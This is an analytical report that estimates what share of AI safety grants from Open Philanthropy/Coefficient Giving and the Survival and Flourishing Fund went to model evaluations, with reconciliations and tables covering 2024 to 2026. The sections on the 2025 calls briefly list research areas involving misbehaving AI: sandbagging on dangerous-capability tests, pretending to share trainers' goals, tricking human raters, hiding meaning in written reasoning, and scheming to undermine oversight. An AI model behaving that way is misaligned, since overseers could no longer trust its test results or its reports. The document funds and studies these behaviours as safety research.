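The post doesn't explain the projection, but it is easy to reconstruct. If 68% of $28 million (about $19 million) went to evaluations, $9 million was left for everything else. Scaling that $9 million from ten months to twelve gives $10.8 million, so the projection seems to assume that other grants would continue at the same pace through December.

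The named evaluation grants for 2024 total at least $20.8 million, which supports the analyst's figure of $19 million. The analyst may have missed Apollo's $2.18 million in general support, and without it the total is $18.6 million. If the 68% is wrong, the error is more likely in the $9 million.

### More for evaluations, less for everything else

Open Philanthropy spent more on evaluations and less on other technical research, and the 68% reflects both changes. The post measures only the fall in spending on other research, because it gives no evaluation totals for 2022 or 2023. The evidence that evaluation spending rose comes from the benchmark program, which made nearly all of its grants in 2024.

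The drop in other technical grants since 2023 roughly doubled the share that went to evaluations. If those grants had continued at their 2023 rate, they would have reached about $36 million in ten months, and the same $19 million for evaluations would have been 34% of the total. At the 2022 rate, the share would have been 27%.

Open Philanthropy's own explanations of its technical safety spending point mainly to staffing and a shortage of promising projects, not to taking money from other research to pay for tests. In its review of 2024, it said this spending had been too slow, mainly because it had difficulty hiring qualified senior people and was disappointed with the results of earlier technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical portfolio late that year after a search for a senior outsider failed, wrote in a forum comment that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the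 work back, though the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

The two changes may still be connected. Ajeya Cotra, who managed the technical portfolio before Favaloro, also led the benchmark call. Running the call may have taken staff time away from other grants. The public records don't show whether it did, because they list only the grants that Open Philanthropy made.

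### Grants that hadn't appeared yet

An Open Philanthropy employee who worked on technical safety grants replied to the post and agreed with most of it, including the large role of the benchmark call. But the employee pointed out that the year wasn't over and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet, so the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the 2022 and 2023 totals.

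Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the policy in late 2024. The communications team drafted a description of the grant, and the person who had investigated the grant approved it. Sometimes the grantee reviewed it too. Publication could also wait until the grantee issued a press release or staff cleared a backlog. Under the current policy, in Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries typically appear within a few months. The funder rarely leaves a grant out, but may do so if, for example, publicity could endanger the grantee.

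Grants also don't always appear in the order they were awarded. One version of Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* has the October 2024 grant for the University of Maryland's cybersecurity benchmark at the top, but is missing the $1.05 million awarded to Algorithmic Research Group in August. A reader who saw the October grant could wrongly assume that the list was complete up to September.

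Scaling the total from ten months to twelve accounts for November and December, but not for the delay before grants appear in the list. If every grant took three months to appear, a list downloaded in late October would cover only about seven months of grants. The $9 million would then scale to about $15.4 million for the year, and the fall since 2022 would be 75% rather than 83%.

One missing grant probably matters more than the general delay. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records $12 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2024 for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, to pass on as its own grants for technical AI safety. The analyst's $9 million for non-evaluation work is too small to include this grant, and known benchmark grants already account for nearly all of the $19 million. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy hadn't published the grant yet,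 though the analyst could also have misclassified it.

Adding the $12 million to the $28 million lowers the evaluation share from 68% to 48%. Other technical spending for 2024 rises from a projected $10.8 million to $22.8 million, which is 63% below 2022. That is still a steep fall, but the new total is more than twice the post's figure. The record doesn't show how FAR AI divided the money, and some of it may have paid for evaluations.

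Open Philanthropy's own totals also suggest that the share was below two-thirds. It reported committing roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024 and spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for agents, so evaluations received about half. The full-year total was nearly 80% higher than the $28 million on the website in October.

The $28 million and $50 million figures can mostly be reconciled. At the same monthly pace, $28 million would have become $33.6 million by the end of December, and the FAR AI grant brings that to $45.6 million. A few late entries could account for the remaining $4 million or so. Both of the funder's figures are rounded, so a more exact comparison would not be useful.

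The $25 million covers only agent benchmarks, so one half slightly understates the share that went to evaluations. Adding Apollo's general support raises the share to 54%. A broader count that also includes the $1.68 million in Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)* would raise it to 58%. These percentages assume that the funder included both grants in its $50 million.

Some later accounts have applied the analyst's 68%, which was a share of $28 million, to the funder's larger total. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts AI safety spending at about $50 million in 2024, "with 68% going to evaluations/benchmarking". That would be about $34 million, which is $15 million more than the analyst found and $9 million more than Open Philanthropy reported spending on agent benchmarks.

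### Grants outside the focus area

Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy funded much of the training of technical researchers through a separate program, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The analyst's second step excluded these grants because it kept only one focus area.

Some of the grants left out of the $28 million are large. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.38 million for the MATS training program. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2.16 million over three years for FAR.AI, which does its own technical research. Under the same program, Open Philanthropy listed $318,272 for the technical course of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator and $189,350 for a research mentorship program. Adding these four grants to the $28 million lowers the evaluation share to 58%. Also adding the $12 million for regranting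 lowers it to 42%.

The omission has less effect on the comparison between years. The 2022 and 2023 totals use the same filter, so they should leave out the same kinds of grants. The comparison would be skewed only if Open Philanthropy had moved work from one program to the other, or if one program had grown much faster than the other.

Filtering by focus area can also leave out evaluation money. Open Philanthropy listed a $6.8 million grant to Pattern Labs under the broader focus area "Global Catastrophic Risks", with the title "Technological Risk Mitigation", which doesn't show what the money was for. If the whole grant paid for tests of AI models, adding it to both the evaluation total and the technical safety total would raise the evaluation share from 68% to 74%.

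A grant's label can differ between copies of the list. Good Ventures tags a $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as AI risk, while Open Philanthropy lists it under biosecurity. This difference wouldn't have changed the 68%, because the third step excludes policy grants anyway.

Excluding policy grants is reasonable if the question is how Open Philanthropy divides its research money, but it leaves out a lot of funding. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy listed $6 million for a policy center at the RAND Corporation, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation and $3 million for the Center for Responsible Innovation. Including just these three grants would lower the share for evaluations to 48%, so the two-thirds figure applies only to technical safety grants, not to AI safety grants as a whole.

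### A partial recount

Since October 2024, the database has gained new entries and at least one existing entry has changed. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* records $2.4 million for research projects mentored by Ethan Perez. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what appears to be the same grant at $680,000 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025. If the analyst counted $2.4 million, repeating the calculation with $680,000 would raise the evaluation share from 68% to about 72% without any increase in Open Philanthropy's evaluation funding.

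Grants that can be identified by name allow a rough recount. On the evaluation side there is at least $20.8 million. On the other side, four grants are easy to classify:

- $12 million to FAR AI for regranting
- $737,000 for interpretability work
- $680,000 for the alignment projects, at the revised amount
- $100,000 to the University of Michigan for research on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check

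These four total $13.5 million, which would put the evaluation share at 61%. The true share is probably lower, because the count of evaluation grants is much closer to complete than the count of grants for other research, and every further grant for other research would reduce the share. Dividing the $20.8 million by the funder's total of $50 million gives 42%, which is probably too low because some of the untraced grants in that total will be for evaluations. The best single estimate is one half, which comes from Open Philanthropy's own figures and lies near the middle of this range.

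A shorter list of grants can give a much higher share for evaluations. The version of the Good Ventures list with the Maryland grant at the top shows ten grants from July to October 2024. Excluding the two to policy organizations, they total $5.29 million, and four benchmark grants make up 73% of that. If a University of Oxford grant for "LLM Research Replication" also funds model testing, the share is 84%. With so few grants, one large grant for other research could bring the share below half.

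### The argument over what the money buys

The analyst objected to the large share that went to evaluations, and also concluded that very few technical grants went directly to making AI systems safe. This conclusion rests on the post's distinction between "direct" work, which aims to improve safety today, and "investment", which is meant to bring benefits later. Interpretability, robustness and control count as direct work, while training and evaluation count as investment.

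This reflected a worry that evaluations might show when dangerous systems arrive without stopping anyone from building them or prompting anyone to act afterwards. The employee who replied accepted that tests don't create new ways to make AI safer, but argued that tests can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards, especially costly ones, by showing what a model can do and how fast models are improving. The employee therefore also rejected the claim that few grants were directly about safety.

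The disagreement is about whether people act on test results, which grant records can't show. Open Philanthropy reported that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks it had funded to help assess whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. This is useful evidence that people run the tests, though it comes from the funder, and it doesn't show whether a result led anyone to delay a model or add a safeguard.

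Moving evaluations into the "direct" category would change the post's conclusion about safety work, but it would leave the 68% exactly where it was.

### The same money against larger totals

The share also falls if the denominator includes more than Open Philanthropy's technical grants. An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, estimates that Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of the $111.2 million in 2024 funding it covers. The next largest entries are the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation with $10 million, and an OpenAI grant program with $9.9 million. Five smaller entries make up the other $14.5 million.

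These figures from the overview are based on 2024 grant data. A reader posted a separate table under the overview that gives $80 million for Open Philanthropy and $189 million in total. That table projects Open Philanthropy's giving from past amounts and includes AI companies and a British government taskforce. The overview's estimate, which is later, is better for this purpose because it uses actual 2024 grants and leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

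The table below compares the analyst's $19 million and the funder's $25 million with each total. It also includes the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later reported for 2024.

| Total for 2024 | Amount | Share if evaluations received $19M | Share if evaluations received $25M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants published by late October | $28M | 68% | Not comparable |
| Open Philanthropy's technical research commitments | $50M | 38% | 50% |
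| Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in the overview | $63.6M | 30% | 39% |
| All funders in the overview | $111.2M | 17% | 22% |
| Coefficient Giving's figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | 11% | 15% |

The $19 million stops in October, so it is a poor match for every total except the first, since the others cover the full year. The $25 million fits the full-year totals better. Even then, the 22% for the whole field understates total evaluation funding, because it divides one funder's benchmark grants by all funders' AI safety grants, and other funders also paid for evaluations.

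It is less clear what the $63.6 million covers. The overview defines its subject as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, but the figure probably includes some policy work, because it is well above the $50 million that Open Philanthropy reported for technical projects. The figure may also leave out grants that Open Philanthropy published after January 2025.

The 2023 figures are another reason to be careful about combining the two sources. The overview gives Open Philanthropy about $46 million for AI safety that year, while the analyst found $43.4 million for technical work excluding evaluations. If the two figures were comparable, less than $3 million would be left for policy and evaluations combined, which is implausibly little. The two authors must have used different definitions or downloaded the list at different times.

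Coefficient Giving's $168 million is larger than the overview's estimate for the entire field. It includes fieldbuilding, so training and outreach may account for much of the difference from the $50 million. Open Philanthropy listed several large capacity-building grants in late 2024, including $6.6 million for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, but the funder hasn't published a list of the grants behind the $168 million. The $168 million is still the safest of these totals to compare with 2025, because Coefficient Giving reported that year's $351 million on the same basis. Compared with the analyst's 68%, almost any later share would look like a steep drop in evaluation funding.

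## Did the evaluation share hold after 2024?

The evaluation share very probably fell after 2024, at least within technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 evaluation grants that can be identified by name make up a small part of the new total. It's harder to tell whether the funder spent more or fewer dollars on evaluations, because it ran a second call for evaluation projects in early 2025 but published no total for what it paid out.

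### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

Open Philanthropy had opened the new call by 5 February 2025. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the forum post that announced it, offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant and set a deadline of 1 April. The 2023 benchmark call had offered at most about $3 million. The new call covered benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluations, and outside access to models.

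The benchmarks had to test AI agents on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy was most interested in agents' ability to do AI research, carry out cyberattacks, adapt rapidly to unfamiliar and hostile environments, and undermine human oversight through means such as scheming or persuasion. Applicants could propose other abilities if they explained why a catastrophe would depend on them.

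The tasks also had to be much harder. In 2023 the funder had asked for tasks that take an expert a few hours or more, but it now wanted tasks that take world-class experts days. Models were catching up with the existing tests. On LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories. Models had scored under 2% on FrontierMath when it was released, and OpenAI had since reported 25% for its o3 model.

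Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. An easy test can't do this because a model that passes it may still not be dangerous, although one that fails probably isn't. These grants are easier to classify than those of 2023 because a benchmark that met this requirement would almost always be a dangerous-capability test, whereas the earlier call also paid for tests of office work and data science.

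The part on the science of evaluations was broader. Researchers could study how scores change with a model's size or with improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. They could also study how abilities relate to each other and how results can mislead. The abilities didn't have to be dangerous, as long as the findings would also apply to dangerous ones.

The third part addressed the trouble outside testers already had getting enough access to companies' models, which tighter security was likely to make worse. Open Philanthropy offered to fund ways of testing a model without exposing it to theft, along with shared testing software and audits whose results others can verify.

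A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived, but that the other two parts still had plenty of room for more proposals, especially outside access. Benchmarks may therefore have received most of the money, but the post was written before the deadline and doesn't show which proposals were funded.

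The announcement may have reached fewer people than it should have. One commenter hadn't realized it was official, because a single user with initials for a name had posted it. Another thought the call was a poor use of money, since companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and no decision could be based on benchmarks like Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The employee who posted the call replied that companies weren't the main audience, and that Cybench gives some evidence about risk but tests need to be harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them. The employee was accepting part of the criticism, and the need for better tests was also the funder's reason for opening the call.

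### What the evaluations call paid for

When Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call in 2024, it reported $25 million in grants. Its closing notice for the evaluations call, dated 14 April 2025, doesn't include a grant total. In that notice, Open Philanthropy only invites people with later proposals to apply to a general call on AI governance and policy.

Two grant descriptions mention the evaluations call. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3.39 million over three years, awarded in June 2025, for Dawn Song's team to test models on every stage of a cyberattack. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* records $1,922,145 over two years for Tatsunori Hashimoto to develop capability measures that depend less on factors such as style. The Berkeley grant fits the call's part on catastrophic risks, while the Stanford grant better fits the part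 on the science of evaluations.

Together they come to at least $5.31 million. Even for the benchmark call, the 17 grants that name it, from 2023 and 2024, add up to only about three-quarters of its reported total.

The largest possible addition is a grant to the OpenMined Foundation, which Good Ventures describes as $10,943,400 over two years for work on PySyft, the foundation's privacy software, and on secure enclaves for evaluating advanced models. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, so a tester could examine a model there without the company handing it over. This purpose closely matches the third part of the call. Good Ventures doesn't mention a call or an award date, only that the grant follows support from September 2023, so it could be a 2024 grant.

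The $615,000 grant for zero-knowledge proofs at the University of Illinois, which came from a governance call in February 2025, raises the same question of classification. Its title mentions only "Secure AI Audits", but according to the full description in Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, the research is for third-party evaluations of models, which is a stronger reason to count the grant.

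The narrow count still excludes the Illinois grant because it pays for a tool that helps testers rather than for a test. OpenMined's grant also pays for such a tool, so treating it differently because it is larger would be inconsistent. The clearest solution is to report grants for these access tools on a separate line. They total $11.56 million, more than twice the combined value of the two confirmed grants from the call.

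### The technical safety call

Open Philanthropy ran a broader call for technical safety research at about the same time, with a deadline of 15 April 2025. It expected to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months, and had more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites and set a high bar for three.

Three of the 21 areas fit the definition of an evaluation without much argument:

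- control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if AI systems tried to get around them
- tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behavior, for instance by "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose in a dangerous-capability test
- searches for inputs that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent, which is a form of red-teaming

Another five areas are borderline. Researchers in these areas study how models behave under particular conditions, such as whether a model pretends to share its trainers' goals or tricks human raters into giving it high scores. Including them brings the total to eight areas, or 38%. The area called "interpretability benchmarks" doesn't belong despite its name, because those benchmarks compare methods for looking inside models rather than the models themselves.

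The number of areas is a poor guide to how the money was distributed, since one area could attract dozens of grants and another none. Open Philanthropy's call did not list a budget for each area.

The final size of the call is also uncertain. In his letter, Berger credits it with much of the growth in technical safety giving, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $157 million covers everything the technical team gave, so grants from the call totaled less than that, though quite possibly more than the $40 million planned.

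Berger's explanation for the growth also helps explain why the evaluation share would fall. In 2024, a lack of staff and fundable projects had held down spending on everything except benchmarks. By early 2025, better AI models had made useful safety experiments easier to run, and the field's main shortages were money and people, no longer promising lines of research. The team also changed how it approved grants under the call to move faster. As the 2024 limits eased, other research could grow even if the funder's interest in evaluations stayed the same.

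### Why $400 million can't be compared with $28 million

The 2026 digest of AI safety funders puts Coefficient Giving's total at about $400 million, the sum of 226 public grants from two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. This could be too low because it leaves out any AI safety grants that aren't public. The compiler didn't know how much those came to, and noted only that the funder gave around $1 billion to all causes that year. The total could also be too high if the second fund paid for work on other catastrophic risks.

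The outside analyst's 68% for 2024 was a share of $28 million, a total that covered grants only through late October and left out policy. The digest's total includes policy grants and covers a whole year, so comparing the two totals would wrongly suggest that giving rose fourteenfold.

The funder's own figures show much less growth. Technical safety giving grew 3.4-fold on Berger's figures. The broader total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew 2.1-fold, from $168 million to $351 million. Judging by the funder's descriptions, each comparison appears to use the same definition for both years.

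The 68% share cannot apply to the digest's total, because that would put evaluations funding in 2025 at $272 million, more than the $157 million the funder gave to all technical safety work.

Berger's figures are the best basis for calculating a share because they separate research from fieldbuilding and policy. His $46 million for 2024 is slightly below the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy reported earlier. If the total was $46 million, the $25 million for agent benchmarks was 54% of technical safety giving in 2024 instead of 50%.

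### A count of 35 grants from 2025

Two pages of public records give a sample of 35 AI grants. One is Open Philanthropy's list of 25 grants, most or all of them apparently from early 2025. For example, Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* dates one of the small SecureBio grants to March 2025. That grant funded a measurement of how well a group of experts does on a virology benchmark, for comparison with AI models. The other page, from Good Ventures, lists ten grants awarded in June 2025.

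The longer list gives no amount for one grant, to the University of Texas at Austin for work on complexity theory. A later list from Open Philanthropy gives the amount as $1.65 million, and the totals below include it.

| Sample | All grants | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 grants, about early 2025 | $29.6M | $0.9M (3%) | $5.0M (17%) |
| 10 grants, June 2025 | $16.3M | $3.4M (21%) | $3.4M (21%) |
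| All 35 | $45.9M | $4.3M (9%) | $8.4M (18%) |
| All 35, without policy grants | $20.2M | $4.3M (21%) | $8.4M (42%) |

The last row comes closest to the analyst's method for 2024. It leaves out ten grants for policy, advocacy or AI governance, along with general support for SeedAI and a leadership training program, neither of which is clearly technical. The narrow count excludes the access tools throughout.

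On that basis, evaluations received between 21% and 42% of the technical money in the sample, well below 68%. But two grants account for nearly all of the evaluation money. The Berkeley cyberoffense benchmark makes up 79% of the narrow count, and the wide count adds only Epoch's general support.

The June list shows how unstable such shares are. Without policy grants, it totals $5.17 million, and the Berkeley benchmark grant makes up 66% of that. Taken alone, the list might suggest that the evaluation share hadn't changed since 2024, but if Berkeley's award had come a month later, the list would have included no clear evaluation grants.

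The June share also depends on how evaluations are defined. Four of the June grants, worth $1.36 million, paid for studies of how models behave. Two of them concern encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning carries a hidden meaning. If all four count as evaluations, the June share rises from 66% to 92%, and the narrow share for the whole sample, without policy, rises from 21% to 28%. They are probably better classified as research on the causes of bad behavior, although that research will require testing models.

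The 35 grants are the ones on two pages, not a random sample, and they make up about a ninth of the $400 million in the digest. They are enough to show that the evaluation share wasn't near two-thirds in every period of 2025, but not to give a reliable figure for the year.

Including evaluation grants from outside the sample gives a better estimate of the dollar amount. Stanford's $1.92 million grant and Daniel Kang's $265,000 grant for hacking benchmarks bring the narrow count to $6.5 million. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records two more grants totaling $2.12 million, which belong in the wide count.

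| Evaluation grants found by name, 2025 | Amount | Compared with $157M |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | $6.5M | 4% |
| Wide count | $12.7M | 8% |
| Wide count plus access tools | $24.3M | 15% |

These amounts are minimums, and the last row assumes that OpenMined's grant was from 2025. General support could add a lot to them. For instance, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports FAR.AI's funding commitments for 2025 and lists Coefficient Giving among the principal supporters. If $10 million of those commitments was general support from Coefficient Giving, and if evaluation counts as one of FAR.AI's activities, the wide count would rise to $22.7 million.

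### When dollars rise and the share falls

Suppose that Open Philanthropy doubled its evaluation money in 2025, from $25 million to $50 million. Measured against Berger's totals, the share would still have dropped by more than 20 percentage points:

| | 2024 | 2025 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $25M | $50M |
| Other technical safety work | $21M | $107M |
| Total | $46M | $157M |
| Evaluation share | 54% | 32% |

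Evaluation organizations would have had twice as much to spend, even though their share of funding would have declined steeply. The share fell because money for other work grew about fivefold.

The share almost certainly fell in 2025. Evaluations would have had to receive about $85 million that year to stay at 54%, and even the most generous count of named grants is $61 million short of that, equal to about 18 more grants the size of Berkeley's. Some evaluation grants are surely missing from the count, but they are unlikely to add up to that much.

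Whether funding rose or fell in dollar terms is much less certain. The named grants for 2024 came to at least $20.8 million, compared with $6.5 million on the narrow count for 2025. Another $15 million in unpublished grants from the evaluations call would close the gap, and with grants of up to $5 million, that could be as few as three awards. Many 2024 recipients also had funding for up to two years and did not yet need a new grant.

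Part of the apparent fall in share may come from evaluation funding moving between departments. Ajeya Cotra ran the 2023 benchmark call while she managed the technical safety portfolio. The 2025 evaluations call seems to have belonged to the governance side, since Open Philanthropy announced it as a way to improve evaluations "for AI governance" and sent late applicants to the governance call. If so, the $157 million may not include the Berkeley and Stanford grants.

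Adding any missing evaluation grants to both the evaluation money and the total corrects this. For example, if the call paid out $25 million from a governance budget, the technical total would rise to $182 million and the call's share would be 14%, rather than the 0% found by counting only the technical team's grants.

### What the 2026 totals can show

Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Grantmakers had to choose between expanding existing recipients, which moves money quickly, and helping to start organizations that could use much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. If the two conflicted, he preferred the longer-term growth.

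The outlook changed within months. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone and expected its 2026 total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding to pass $1 billion. The digest's estimate for the year is also about $1 billion.

On the funder's figures, the total would nearly triple from $351 million, so evaluation money would also have to nearly triple to keep its share. Even 5% of $1 billion would be $50 million, twice the total paid out under the benchmark call. The evaluation share could therefore fall in 2026 even if the funder's evaluation budget were its largest ever.

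A count for 2026 isn't possible yet. Coefficient Giving hasn't broken down the August commitments or the expected total by research area. Because of the usual publication delay, many of the August awards may not appear in the public list until around the end of the year.

Evaluation grants may also be harder to identify than in 2024, when many grant descriptions named a call for proposals devoted to benchmarks. Coefficient Giving accepted proposals until 25 January 2026 for a governance call covering technical AI governance, policy, law and international coordination, with grants typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year. If an evaluation project is funded through that call, its description will say "AI governance", as the Illinois grant's does, and readers will have to tell from the rest of the text that it involves testing.

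## How much did the Survival and Flourishing Fund give to evaluation organizations?

In its four main funding rounds from 2023 to 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $5.1 million for two evaluation organizations, METR and Apollo Research. Nearly two-thirds of that was one grant in early 2023. Adding Palisade Research, FAR AI and SecureBio, which also do other work, brings the total to $14.2 million. The share going to METR and Apollo fell in every round, from 15% to under 2%, but with so few grants, the decline is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

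### How the fund sets its amounts

The fund asks recommenders to judge the applications. There were six in each 2023 round and twelve in each of the next two years. For every applicant, a recommender states how much value each additional dollar would bring. A recommender might rate an organization's first $100,000 very highly and see little use in giving it more. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money, sets the weights that determine how much each recommender can allocate.

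Software then calculates the grants through the S-Process ("Simulation Process"). Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes it from a recommender's side in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. The recommenders take turns until their budgets run out. On each turn, the software gives $1,000 of a recommender's money to the applicant that person now values most. In 2024 and 2025, the software also simulated an extra participant, the "synthetic mean recommender", whose ratings were the average of everyone else's.

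An applicant therefore needs one recommender who values it highly, whom Mowshowitz calls a champion, rather than broad approval. Recommenders also have little time to find out what applicants do. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge and read most of them once.

Speculation Grants are early payments that a separate group of trusted people can approve before the recommenders finish. They also help screen applications: according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had received one. The early money counts toward the final recommendation, so adding the two counts it twice. If the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, the recipient keeps the grant and gets nothing more.

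Matching Pledges, introduced in 2025, are paid only if other donors give. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. The software gave applicants who accepted a pledge a boost, and its calculations accounted for the outside money they would have to raise.

### The grants by round

The table uses the amounts recommended in each round. A dash means that the organization isn't on that round's list.

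| Recipient | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $3,247,000 | – | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| Apollo Research | – | $882,500 | $251,000 | – |
| **Narrow count** | **$3,247,000** | **$882,500** | **$455,000** | **$548,000** |
| Palisade Research | – | $565,627 | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
| FAR AI | $3,091,000 | $876,577 | $383,000 | $919,000 |
| SecureBio | – | $548,000 | $254,000 | $754,000 |
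| **Wide count** | **$6,338,000** | **$2,872,704** | **$1,678,000** | **$3,354,000** |
| Whole round | $21M | $18.78M | $19.01M | $34.33M |
| Narrow share | 15.5% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Wide share | 30.2% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.8% |

The first amount listed for METR went to its predecessor, the Evals Team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names the team in the purpose column, so the grant belongs in the narrow count. FAR AI's amount for the same round is the sum of two entries, $2,028,000 for the organization and $1,063,000 for its "Labs".

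The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a total of $204,000 for METR, including a $20,000 Speculation Grant.

The late 2023 round is the easiest to misread, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists its grants in several columns. Apollo's total consists of $277,169 through Lightspeed Grants, $490,000 through the fund itself and $115,331 through Survival and Flourishing .Com, a partner organization. The fund had started accepting for-profit companies that round and expected to pay them through this partner, according to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). The fund's own column omits 44% of Apollo's money. Leaving out all Lightspeed grants lowers Apollo's total to $605,331 but raises its share of the round to 6.6%, because the round shrinks to $9.16 million.

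FAR AI is the least certain entry. The wide count includes it on the assumption that evaluation was already one of its activities in 2023, which the grant lists don't confirm. Without FAR AI, the wide share would be 15.5%, 10.6%, 6.8% and 7.1% in the four rounds, and the early 2023 share would fall by half.

The four rounds also leave out grants from the fund's Initiative Committee. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, published by Estonian World (2026), names Epoch AI and METR among the organizations Tallinn has supported through the fund, but Epoch isn't on any of the four lists. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* records $600,000 from the committee in 2024. That is more than METR and Apollo received together that year, and adding it would raise the 2024 wide count by 36%. Calculating the grant's share of the fund's 2024 giving would require the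 committee's total.

### The 2025 round, step by step

The 2025 round is the largest and the best documented. How much of it went to evaluations depends on how many of the four organizations count:

| Organization added | Amount | Running total | Share of $34.33M |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $548,000 | 1.6% |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $1,681,000 | 4.9% |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $2,600,000 | 7.6% |
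| SecureBio | $754,000 | $3,354,000 | 9.8% |

The choice of denominator matters less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of the round, estimated the AI portion at $29.4 million, of which METR received 1.9%. Its minimum for biosecurity is $2,254,000, exactly what SecureBio and SecureDNA received together, so the analyst almost certainly counted both as biosecurity groups. Any share calculated from the AI total should therefore either leave SecureBio out of the evaluation money or add its funding to the total. Leaving it out puts the evaluation share at 8.8%.

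Much of the 2025 money was conditional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the terms of each pledge, and the last column below follows from them:

| Organization | Speculation Grant | Matching Pledge | Tallinn's money per outside dollar | Deadline | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $120,000 | $428,000 | $1 | 30 September 2026 | $428,000 |
| Palisade Research | $205,000 | $928,000 | $1 | 31 March 2026 | $928,000 |
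| FAR AI | $200,000 | $719,000 | $0.25 | 30 September 2026 | $2,876,000 |
| SecureBio | $20,000 | None | – | – | None |

For METR, Palisade and FAR AI, the Speculation Grant and the pledge add up to the whole recommendation, so the recommenders' decisions gave them no unconditional money beyond their early grants. Only SecureBio was due a further payment that didn't depend on other donors ($734,000).

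Pledges made up $2,075,000, or 62%, of the total for the four organizations, compared with 28% for the round as a whole. Because applicants decided whether to ask for a pledge and had a reason to ask for one, the difference is not evidence of doubt about evaluations.

Without the pledges, the four organizations were due at most $1,279,000. Even that could be too high, because another $0.88 million of the round was Speculation Grants that were also Matching Pledges. The published table doesn't identify them, so METR's $120,000 might have been conditional too.

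If the share counts only unconditional money, the denominator should also exclude pledges. Without the $9.71 million in pledges, the round totals $24.62 million, and the four organizations' $1,279,000 is 5.2% of that. METR and Palisade alone would have 1.3%, compared with 4.9% when pledges count in full.

All of these deadlines have passed, but the recommendation tables don't show which organizations raised enough. FAR AI needed much more than the others, though its reported commitments of over $30 million from several funders suggest that it could have raised the $2.9 million.

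The fund's cumulative list can cause a different error. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, which reproduces the list, shows $1,535,000 plus a separate $500,000 pledge for the AI Futures Project. A spreadsheet that keeps only the first number in each entry would leave out the pledges.

### Trend or chance?

The differences between rounds mostly reflect changes in particular recipients and recommenders. If there is a trend, it is away from evaluations, but the evidence is weak.

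The narrow count covers two organizations, which both received money in the same round only in 2024. Apollo is not on the 2025 list, but the list leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so it doesn't show whether recommenders turned Apollo down or Apollo didn't apply. If Apollo had received its 2024 amount again, the narrow share in 2025 would have been 2.3%, almost the same as in 2024.

Funding under the wide count doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the round's total nearly doubled too, so the share rose by only one percentage point. The increase was spread fairly evenly, with Palisade, FAR AI and SecureBio each gaining between $500,000 and $550,000 and METR gaining $344,000.

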